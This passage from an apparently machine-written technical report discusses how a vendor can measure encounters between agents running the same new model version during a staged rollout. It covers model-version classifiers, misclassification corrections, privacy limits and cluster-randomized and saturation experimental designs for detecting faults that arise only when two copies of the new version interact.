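| *Beyond Via* | Abstracts polished by two different models | About 80–90% | 50% |
| *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* | Model families | 80.4% | Not stated |
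| *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* | Individual models | 49.6% | Not stated |

The comparison closest to a rollout is between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, two releases of the same size, which Modarres and colleagues' classifier told apart with 66.4% accuracy. They also fine-tuned a Llama model, varying the strength of the change in small steps. Neighbouring steps were almost indistinguishable, so a minor update may leave no usable trace in a single message.

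Combining messages helps identify the partner's version if that version stays the same. With 25 independent messages and 66% accuracy on each, a majority vote would be right about 95% of the time. But messages from one negotiation aren't independent, and voting makes no sense if the partner's router picks a version for each request.

Business messages may also be harder to classify than test responses. When classifiers chose among eight model families, accuracy was 95% on arguments and advice but 36% on rewriting and 39% on combining sources, tasks that leave a model less freedom. Accuracy was 22–27% on fifty-word extracts after the researchers had paraphrased the text and removed its formatting. Their best method compared each response with other models' answers to the same prompt, but an outsider doesn't know the partner's prompt. The classifiers also choose from a fixed list, so they misattribute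 text from any unlisted model.

New releases make classifiers out of date. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) examines this problem with 23 model versions, although it is about detecting AI-written text. When a new version launches by invitation only, outsiders may at first have no sample of its text to train a classifier on.

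An operator could instead ask its own model to identify the partner. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) found that many models recognised members of their own family with over 90% accuracy but did poorly with most others. These results look better than the near-chance ones in *Know Thyself?*, but recognising a partner's family doesn't identify its version.

Token counts can also help identify an unknown model that can be queried directly. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) sent five texts to an anonymous model and compared its token counts with those of known models. The counts always differed by 75 tokens from those of both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which pointed to the GLM family but couldn't distinguish between the two versions. Other evidence pointed to the 5.3 line, and the model turned out to be GLM-5.3-Flash. This method requires token counts, which a trading partner's agent normally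 doesn't send with its messages.

### How misclassification biases F

Suppose an operator knows its own agents' versions and uses a classifier for its partners'. The new version has 5% of endpoints on each side, F is 0.2, and the classifier is right for 90% of new-version partners and 90% of old-version ones. These figures are invented. In 10,000 encounters, the operator would see:

| Own version and partner's version | True count | Count from the classifier |
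|---|---|---|
| New, new | 120 | 146 |
| New, old | 380 | 354 |
| Old, new | 380 | 1,254 |
| Old, old | 9,120 | 8,246 |

The same-version rate rises from 1.2% to 1.46%, but F falls from 0.2 to 0.1. As with Bergstrom's imperfect labels, most of the 1,400 partners labelled new actually run the old version. If a marketplace used the same classifier on both agents, it would measure a same-version rate of 2.6% and an F of 0.05. If the classifier were 66% accurate for both versions, an operator that classified only its partners would label 36% of them new and measure an F of about 0.03.

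The operator can correct the figures if it knows the error rates. Let α be the share of new-version partners that the classifier labels correctly, and β the share of old-version ones. Then

true share = [measured share − (1 − β)] / (α + β − 1)

In the example, this gives (14% − 10%)/0.8 = 5%. Dividing the covariance by 0.8 also restores F to 0.2. But when p is small, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed mislabelling rate. If the classifier mislabelled 8% of old-version partners and the operator assumed 10%, the corrected share would be 2.6%, about half the true one.

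All of this assumes that the classifier's errors don't depend on the operator's own version. Ko and Geiping found that models in conversation pick up each other's habits. An old-version partner might therefore sound newer when it talks to a new-version agent, and the classifier's results would then show assortment that doesn't exist.

### Surveys of operators

Researchers can avoid the technical problems by asking companies which versions they run and whom their agents deal with. Some surveys have been informative about agents in general, such as a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, cited by Anthropic, which found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people. To measure encounters, researchers would have to ask for the exact model ID used on a particular date, separately for purchasing and sales agents, and the number of messages exchanged with each partner.

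A survey needs answers from both companies in an encounter. If 30% of companies respond, independently of their partners, the survey covers both sides of only 9% of encounters. A better design would start with a random sample of companies and then approach their partners. But many companies may refuse to name their partners, and companies with good records may have unusually orderly upgrades.

### Privacy and commercial secrecy

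Companies have good reasons to hide which model versions they use. A company that reveals a weaker model may get worse prices, as Haiku buyers apparently did in Anthropic's employee market. W3C advises application owners to keep confidential information out of the header that carries additional trace data, or not to send that header to outside systems. Disclosing totals after deals close would be less risky than putting a version number on every message.

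A draft on the IETF's website proposes agent cards that reveal different details to different requesters, so an agent could disclose its model to an auditor but not to a customer. The design also aims to prevent anyone from linking an agent's interactions in different contexts. That protects the operator, but an analyst couldn't tell whether 40 encounters involved one pair of companies or 40 different pairs, and so couldn't calculate a sound margin of error.

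Anthropic says it monitors how the agents in its research system interact without reading individual conversations. It has also published a privacy-preserving analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A vendor could similarly report only the totals of a mixing matrix. Matching customers' text would be more intrusive even if no person read it, because software would have to process the text and the results would show who trades with whom. A vendor would need to check that its contracts allow such matching.

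Aggregation can hide the count in the new-new cell, which is the number that matters most. Early in a rollout, that cell is the smallest in the matrix. In its study of tool calls, Anthropic excluded groups with too few calls or customers. If the new-new cell's 100 encounters came from three pairs of companies, a similar rule would remove it and leave the mixed and old-old cells. Removing that cell alone would not protect the companies, because anyone with the grand total and the other cells could recover it by subtraction. The vendor could instead publish a range, such as "fewer than 200".

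### Reporting a range when partners stay unknown

Some partners' versions will remain unknown whatever the method. The simplest honest report counts them first as all old and then as all new. Suppose an operator has 10,000 encounters with other companies' agents and knows the partner's version in 70% of them:

| | Partner new | Partner old | Partner unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own agent new | 35 | 315 | 150 |
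| Own agent old | 266 | 6,384 | 2,850 |

There are 35 new-new encounters (0.35%) if every unknown partner is old, and 185 (1.85%) if every one is new. The true rate lies in this range if the known versions are correct. If unknown partners resemble known ones, the rate is 0.5%, but companies that disclose their versions may well differ from those that don't.

F could be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.36, depending on the versions of the unknown partners. It is highest if the unknown partners of new-version agents are all new and those of old-version agents are all old, and lowest if the reverse is true. The same two counts give values of only 0.05 and 0.02, a range that excludes even the F of 0.06 among the known partners. An operator that reported F as "0.02 to 0.05" would therefore claim far more precision than it had.

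Knowing only a partner's vendor can narrow the range, because a partner on another vendor's model can't be running the new version. Text classifiers are much better at telling vendors apart than versions. Suppose a classifier assigns 90 of the 150 unknown partners of new-version agents to other vendors. Only 60 could then be running the new version, and the upper limit falls from 1.85% to 0.95%. Modarres and colleagues found an error rate close to one in five across eight families. If a fifth of the 90 labels were wrong and all 18 mislabelled partners ran the new version, the limit would be 1.13%.

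## Planning a rollout stage from the measured rate

A rollout planner must choose the size and duration of each stage. For faults that occur only when two copies of the new version meet, both choices depend on how many same-version encounters a stage produces. The random-mixing estimate of that number can be off by a factor of eight or more.

The fleet in this example is invented. No vendor's measured same-version rate for a deployed fleet has been found, though one could exist in a little-read system card or engineering post. The nearest published figures don't measure this rate. Anthropic couldn't link the separate requests in its study of tool calls, and METR's total of messages among OpenAI's test agents doesn't show which versions exchanged them.

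### One fleet under two routing rules

Suppose agents on one vendor's models take part in 1,000,000 encounters a day, 600,000 of them inside pipelines. In 70% of the pipeline encounters, both agents run the vendor's main model because the worker inherits it from the lead. In the other 30%, one agent is fixed to a different model. Another 250,000 encounters are between two agents that run the main model for different operators, and the remaining 150,000 are between one of the vendor's agents and another vendor's. The vendor now moves 5% of the main model's traffic to a new version.

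| Type of encounter | Daily total | New-new, routing by tenant | New-new, routing by request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside pipelines, inherited model | 420,000 | 21,000 | 1,050 |
| Inside pipelines, fixed other model | 180,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Between operators on the main model | 250,000 | 625 | 625 |
| With other vendors' agents | 150,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 21,625 | 1,675 |

If 5% of agents run the new version, a planner who squares that share expects 2,500 encounters a day between two agents on the new version. Routing by tenant produces almost nine times as many, because every pipeline that inherits its version from an upgraded customer runs entirely on the new version. Routing by request produces a third fewer than the planner's estimate.

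That shortfall arises mainly because the new version has 5% of the main model's traffic but only 4.2% of all endpoints, since some endpoints run the fixed model or belong to other vendors. Random pairing at that 4.2% share would produce about 1,740 encounters, close to the 1,675 under request routing, so who meets whom has little effect. F is therefore almost zero under request routing, compared with about 0.5 under tenant routing.

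### From encounters to days

Suppose the vendor wants to rule out a fault that occurs in more than 1 in 10,000 same-version encounters. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of n independent encounters without a fault would be (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 30,000. After 30,000 encounters with no faults, the vendor can therefore reject any higher rate with 95% confidence. (In general, the number needed is about 3 divided by the rate.)

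At 21,625 encounters a day, tenant routing reaches the required number in 1.4 days. Request routing takes 18 days. The random-mixing estimate is 12 days for both.

Neither total applies to faults that arise only between two organisations, such as in a negotiation. These faults have 625 chances a day to occur under either routing rule, so ruling them out takes 48 days. After two days of tenant routing, a dashboard could correctly show over 43,000 same-version encounters without a fault, even though only 1,250 of them were between organisations.

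The waiting time changes quickly with the size of the stage:

| Share of the main model's traffic | All encounters, by tenant | All encounters, by request | Between operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1 days | 448 days | 1,200 days |
| 5% | 1.4 days | 18 days | 48 days |
| 10% | 0.7 days | 4.5 days | 12 days |
| 25% | 0.2 days | 0.7 days | 1.9 days |

Doubling the share quadruples the daily encounters between operators, so waiting a long time at a small share is an inefficient way to look for these faults. A week at 5% followed by just over ten days at 10% yields the same 30,000 encounters as 48 days at 5%. The drawback is that twice as many customers have the new version while the vendor is still unsure of it.

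At full release the fleet would have 670,000 same-version encounters a day, so a fault at the threshold rate of 1 in 10,000 would occur 67 times a day. If the vendor could tolerate only five a day, it would need to rule out a rate of 1 in 134,000, which takes about 400,000 fault-free encounters. At a 5% rollout, that would take 19 days with tenant routing and 240 days with request routing.

These times assume that monitoring catches every fault and that no faults occur. If monitoring catches only half of them, the vendor needs 60,000 encounters. If one fault appears, the vendor needs about 47,400 encounters in total to reject a fault rate of 1 in 10,000, which takes 76 days for encounters between operators.

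Tenant routing reveals faults sooner, but it also exposes customers to them sooner. A fault that occurs in 1 in 1,000 same-version encounters would appear about 22 times a day under tenant routing and fewer than twice a day under request routing. On average, the first fault appears after the same number of these encounters under both methods, but under tenant routing the early faults fall on a small group of customers whose agents have all switched.

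### When a high count misleads

The calculation treats the 30,000 encounters as independent, but encounters from the same customer usually aren't. Suppose the fleet serves 1,000 customers of equal size, so the 5% stage upgrades 50 of them and each contributes 420 inherited-model encounters a day. Some faults depend on a customer's setup, such as a tool that makes two new copies call each other in a loop. The stage tests only 50 setups for these faults, however long it runs. If none of the 50 shows a fault, nearly 6% of all customers could still have a setup that would trigger one, which would be 58 customers at full release. To get that figure below 1%, the vendor would need to upgrade about 300 customers.

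Large customers make this worse. If one upgraded tenant produces 60% of the 21,000 daily pipeline encounters, the other upgraded tenants produce 8,400 a day and take 3.6 days to reach 30,000, compared with 1.4 days when the large tenant is included.

The same problem arises with tasks. Code searches might make up most of the pipeline encounters and invoice approvals only 1%. The stage would then include 210 same-version encounters a day about invoices, and ruling out a fault specific to them would take 143 days. Bargagli-Stoffi, Tortú and Forastiere (2020), in *Heterogeneous Treatment and Spillover Effects under Clustered Network Interference*, point out that people also differ in how much they respond to what those around them receive, and that knowing who responds more helps to predict the effect in a different population. Their method searches for these subgroups automatically, but a planner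 could start more simply, with a separate count for each major kind of task.

Human oversight can also make a stage's results misleadingly good. Reid and colleagues warn that pilots often have more oversight than the final system, which can hide coordination problems that emerge once that oversight is reduced. If staff approve every hand-off at 5% but not at full release, 30,000 fault-free encounters at 5% are evidence only about supervised agents.

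A vendor with too few encounters between operators can create some in a sandbox, where 30,000 exchanges between new copies can take less than 48 days. But simulated customers are simpler than real ones. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate seen in simulation by a safety factor that reflects how far the simulation can be trusted. With an illustrative factor of 5, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in deployment means ruling out 1 in 50,000 in simulation, which takes 150,000 fault-free exchanges. For rare failures, they prefer deliberate disruption, such as adding a malfunctioning agent, to repeating normal conditions many times.

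### Assigning clusters of operators together

Social networks faced the same shortage years ago. An ordinary A/B test gives a feature to some users and compares them with the rest, assuming that each user responds only to their own version. That assumption holds for a search engine's colour scheme but not for a messaging feature, whose value depends on whether a user's friends have it too.

Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013), in *Graph Cluster Randomization*, ask how often a test reproduces the conditions of a full launch for a given user. Under the simplest of their definitions, the user and all d neighbours must have the feature. If each person gets it independently with probability p, this happens with probability

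p^(d+1)

With one neighbour, the result is p², the random-mixing estimate. With four neighbours and p = 5%, it is 1 in 3.2 million, the same as for a pipeline of five agents with independent draws.

Their remedy is to divide the network into clusters and draw one version for each cluster. The exponent then becomes the number of clusters that contain the user or a neighbour. The chance is 0.25% if an operator and its four partners fall into two clusters, and 5% if they share one.

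One of their procedures for forming clusters would work on a map of which operators trade with each other:

1. Pick any unmarked operator, and mark it along with every operator within two links of it.
2. Repeat until every operator has a mark.
3. Put each operator into a cluster with the nearest of those picked.
4. Draw a version for each cluster.

Suppose such clusters contain 60% of the illustrative fleet's 250,000 daily encounters between operators, and the vendor upgrades 5% of clusters. Each day there are then 7,500 new-new encounters inside clusters and another 250 between them. The total of 7,750 is more than 12 times the 625 that independent assignment produces, and the wait for 30,000 new-new encounters drops from 48 days to about four.

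### The cost in variance

Fewer, larger units provide less independent evidence. If the 1,000 operators form 100 clusters of ten, a 5% stage upgrades only five clusters. All five could still run without a fault even if four in ten clusters had a combination of customers that triggers one.

Assigning upgrades by cluster can raise or lower the variance of an estimated average effect. Ugander and colleagues weight each observation by 1 divided by its chance of occurring. Under independent assignment, an operator whose partners are all upgraded may have a weight in the millions, and the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the number of partners. With suitable clusters, the variance grows at most linearly, provided that the number of operators within reach doesn't grow too fast with each further step through the network.

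They calculate the variance exactly for a ring of units in which each unit has two neighbours, each cluster is a run of adjacent units, and half of the clusters get the feature on average. Scaled to remove the size of the effect and of the ring, the variance is 7.5 when each unit is assigned alone, 4.8 with clusters of three and 12.2 with clusters of twenty. Clusters about the size of a neighbourhood give the lowest variance. In larger clusters, the extra members mostly repeat each other's information.

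Even good clusters give some units a low chance of full exposure. In an example from *Randomized Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander and Yin, 2020), one unit lies within a single cluster and another touches five, so at p = 50% their chances of full exposure are 1/2 and 1/32. Each unit's weight is the inverse of its chance, so the two weights sum to 2 + 32 = 34. A second clustering swaps the two chances. If the experimenter first picks one of the two clusterings at random, each unit's chance is about 27% and the sum falls to 7.5. The paper also cites earlier simulations in which fixed clusters did worse than independent assignment when effects between units were small. Fixed clusters could also do worse for a vendor that expects few two-copy faults.

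Large companies use these designs. In *Network experimentation at scale*, Karrer, Shi and colleagues (2020) describe Facebook's system and two case studies that found significant network effects. With a statistical adjustment for differences between clusters, they found that clusters of unequal size captured those effects better than equal ones, with no loss of accuracy. This is useful for a vendor whose customers vary in size from start-ups to banks. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) confirms that clustering typically increases variance and uses a similar adjustment to offset part of the increase.

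A smaller version of the idea may suit a first stage. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes LinkedIn's "ego-clusters", each built around one member and their connections, and reports that a later method of forming them made the sample five times as large. A vendor could similarly pick ten operators and upgrade only them and their main trading partners.

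### Varying the share between clusters

If whole clusters switch to the new version, new copies inside them meet almost only other new copies, so the vendor can't tell whether a problem comes from the new version itself or from two copies of it meeting. The vendor could use its logs to compare encounters between two new copies with mixed ones, but customers whose agents often meet new copies may differ from others in many ways.

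A two-stage design, also called a randomized saturation design, deals with this by randomizing twice. The experimenter first randomly assigns each cluster a share of units to treat, then picks at random which of its units to treat (Liu and Shaikh, 2026, *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*). Economists have used such designs to study cash transfers, school vouchers, job placement and loans, according to *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026).

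Suppose the vendor has 100 clusters of 100 agents each. It leaves 90 clusters on the old version, upgrades 20% of the agents in five others, and upgrades 80% in the last five. The new version's average share is still 5%. If agents in a cluster pair up at random, about 4% of encounters in the 20% clusters are between two new-version agents, compared with about 64% in the 80% clusters.

*Causal clustering* (2023) explains how to use the contrast by comparing treated units in high-share clusters with those in low-share clusters. Suppose new-version agents need human help on 11% of their tasks where the share is 20%, and on 14% where it is 80%. If the relationship is a straight line, a new copy surrounded by old ones would need help on 10% of tasks, and one surrounded by new ones on 15%. An ordinary rollout at a uniform 5% would show a rate of about 10%, but not that the rate rises with the share.

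How precise is that 5-point effect? Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, derive its standard error, here in standard deviations of the outcome:

SE = 1/(s₂ − s₁) × √{ [nρ(1/f₁ + 1/f₂) + (1 − ρ)(1/(s₁f₁) + 1/(s₂f₂))] / (nC) }

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two shares, f₁ and f₂ the fractions of clusters that have them, n the number of agents per cluster, C the number of clusters and ρ the correlation within a cluster. With ρ = 0.2, the formula gives a standard error of 0.5 standard deviations, which is 2 points if agents' help rates have a standard deviation of 4 points. An effect of 5 points would then be only just detectable. If the vendor had upgraded five whole clusters instead, the standard error for the total effect of switching would have been 0.21 standard deviations. Baird and colleagues show that this trade-off is general,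 because varying the shares reveals effects between units but makes the simple comparison less precise. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) also analyses what a two-stage design can lose when there are no such effects.

The design therefore suits common outcomes such as prices, delays or requests for help. It does not work for a fault that occurs once in 10,000 encounters, where counting fault-free encounters is still more informative.

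Comparing clusters with different shares of the new version can also show whether its gains come at other agents' expense. Baird and colleagues describe a job-training programme that creates no jobs. Trained people find work more often than untrained people in the same town, but only by taking jobs the others would have had, so the total effect is zero. A new model version that replies faster could do the same to sales agents. Its users would win orders from everyone else while its share was small, then lose that advantage at full release. In that case, old-version agents in the 80% clusters would lose more orders than those in untouched clusters. Liu and Shaikh's tests cover that comparison, including whether the effect on every untreated unit stays within a limit fixed in advance.

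### What carries over to agent fleets

These methods mostly come from platforms that decide what each user sees. A model vendor has less control, because many customers pin a version and will refuse any assignment. *The Network Propensity Score* (2022) calls people who never accept a treatment "never-takers" and notes that their chance of receiving it is zero whatever share their group gets.

Refusals reduce the share of new-new encounters faster than the share of upgraded endpoints, because both agents in an encounter must be upgraded. If customers with 40% of endpoints stay on pinned versions, an upgraded cluster reaches a share of 60%, and only about 36% of its internal encounters are new-new. The fleet's 7,750 daily encounters between operators fall to about 2,800, and the wait grows from four days to 11. The vendor still assigned the shares at random, so it can fairly compare clusters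 by the share it offered each one. It can't fairly compare customers who accepted with those who refused, because the reasons for their choice may also affect the results.

Vaccine researchers have had to work with choices of this kind. Halloran (2024), in *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, knows of no vaccine trial that used two-stage randomization, although the theory fits vaccines well. She describes a cholera vaccine study in Bangladesh in which 49,300 of 121,982 eligible women and children received at least two doses. Researchers later grouped the households into 700 neighbourhoods, where coverage mostly ranged from 20% to 80%, and adjusted for differences in who took part. The vaccine's direct benefit shrank as coverage rose and no longer seemed significant at high coverage. A vendor could use the uneven spread of pinned versions in the same way, but the adjustment works only if the vendor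 has measured whatever influenced customers' choices.

Clusters are harder to draw when partners change often. Unlike friendships, which last for years, a purchasing agent's dealings may involve different suppliers every day. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) shows that assigning clusters removes the statistical obstacle only if the clusters match the network through which units affect each other. If the vendor draws its clusters from last month's traffic and they contain only 10% of this month's encounters between operators, the stage yields about 1,800 new-new encounters a day instead of 7,750, and the wait is 17 days. The vendor can redraw the clusters before each stage, but redrawing them during a stage would switch some customers' versions back and forth.

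Some agents do not fit into any cluster. A marketplace's own agent may deal with every operator in the fleet, so its partners would not all be new until every cluster had been upgraded. Baird and colleagues assume that units affect each other only within their own group, and such a hub breaks that assumption by carrying text from upgraded clusters to the ones meant for comparison. Keeping the hub on the old version during the stage would make all its encounters mixed or old-old, but its first new-new encounters would have to wait for a later stage.
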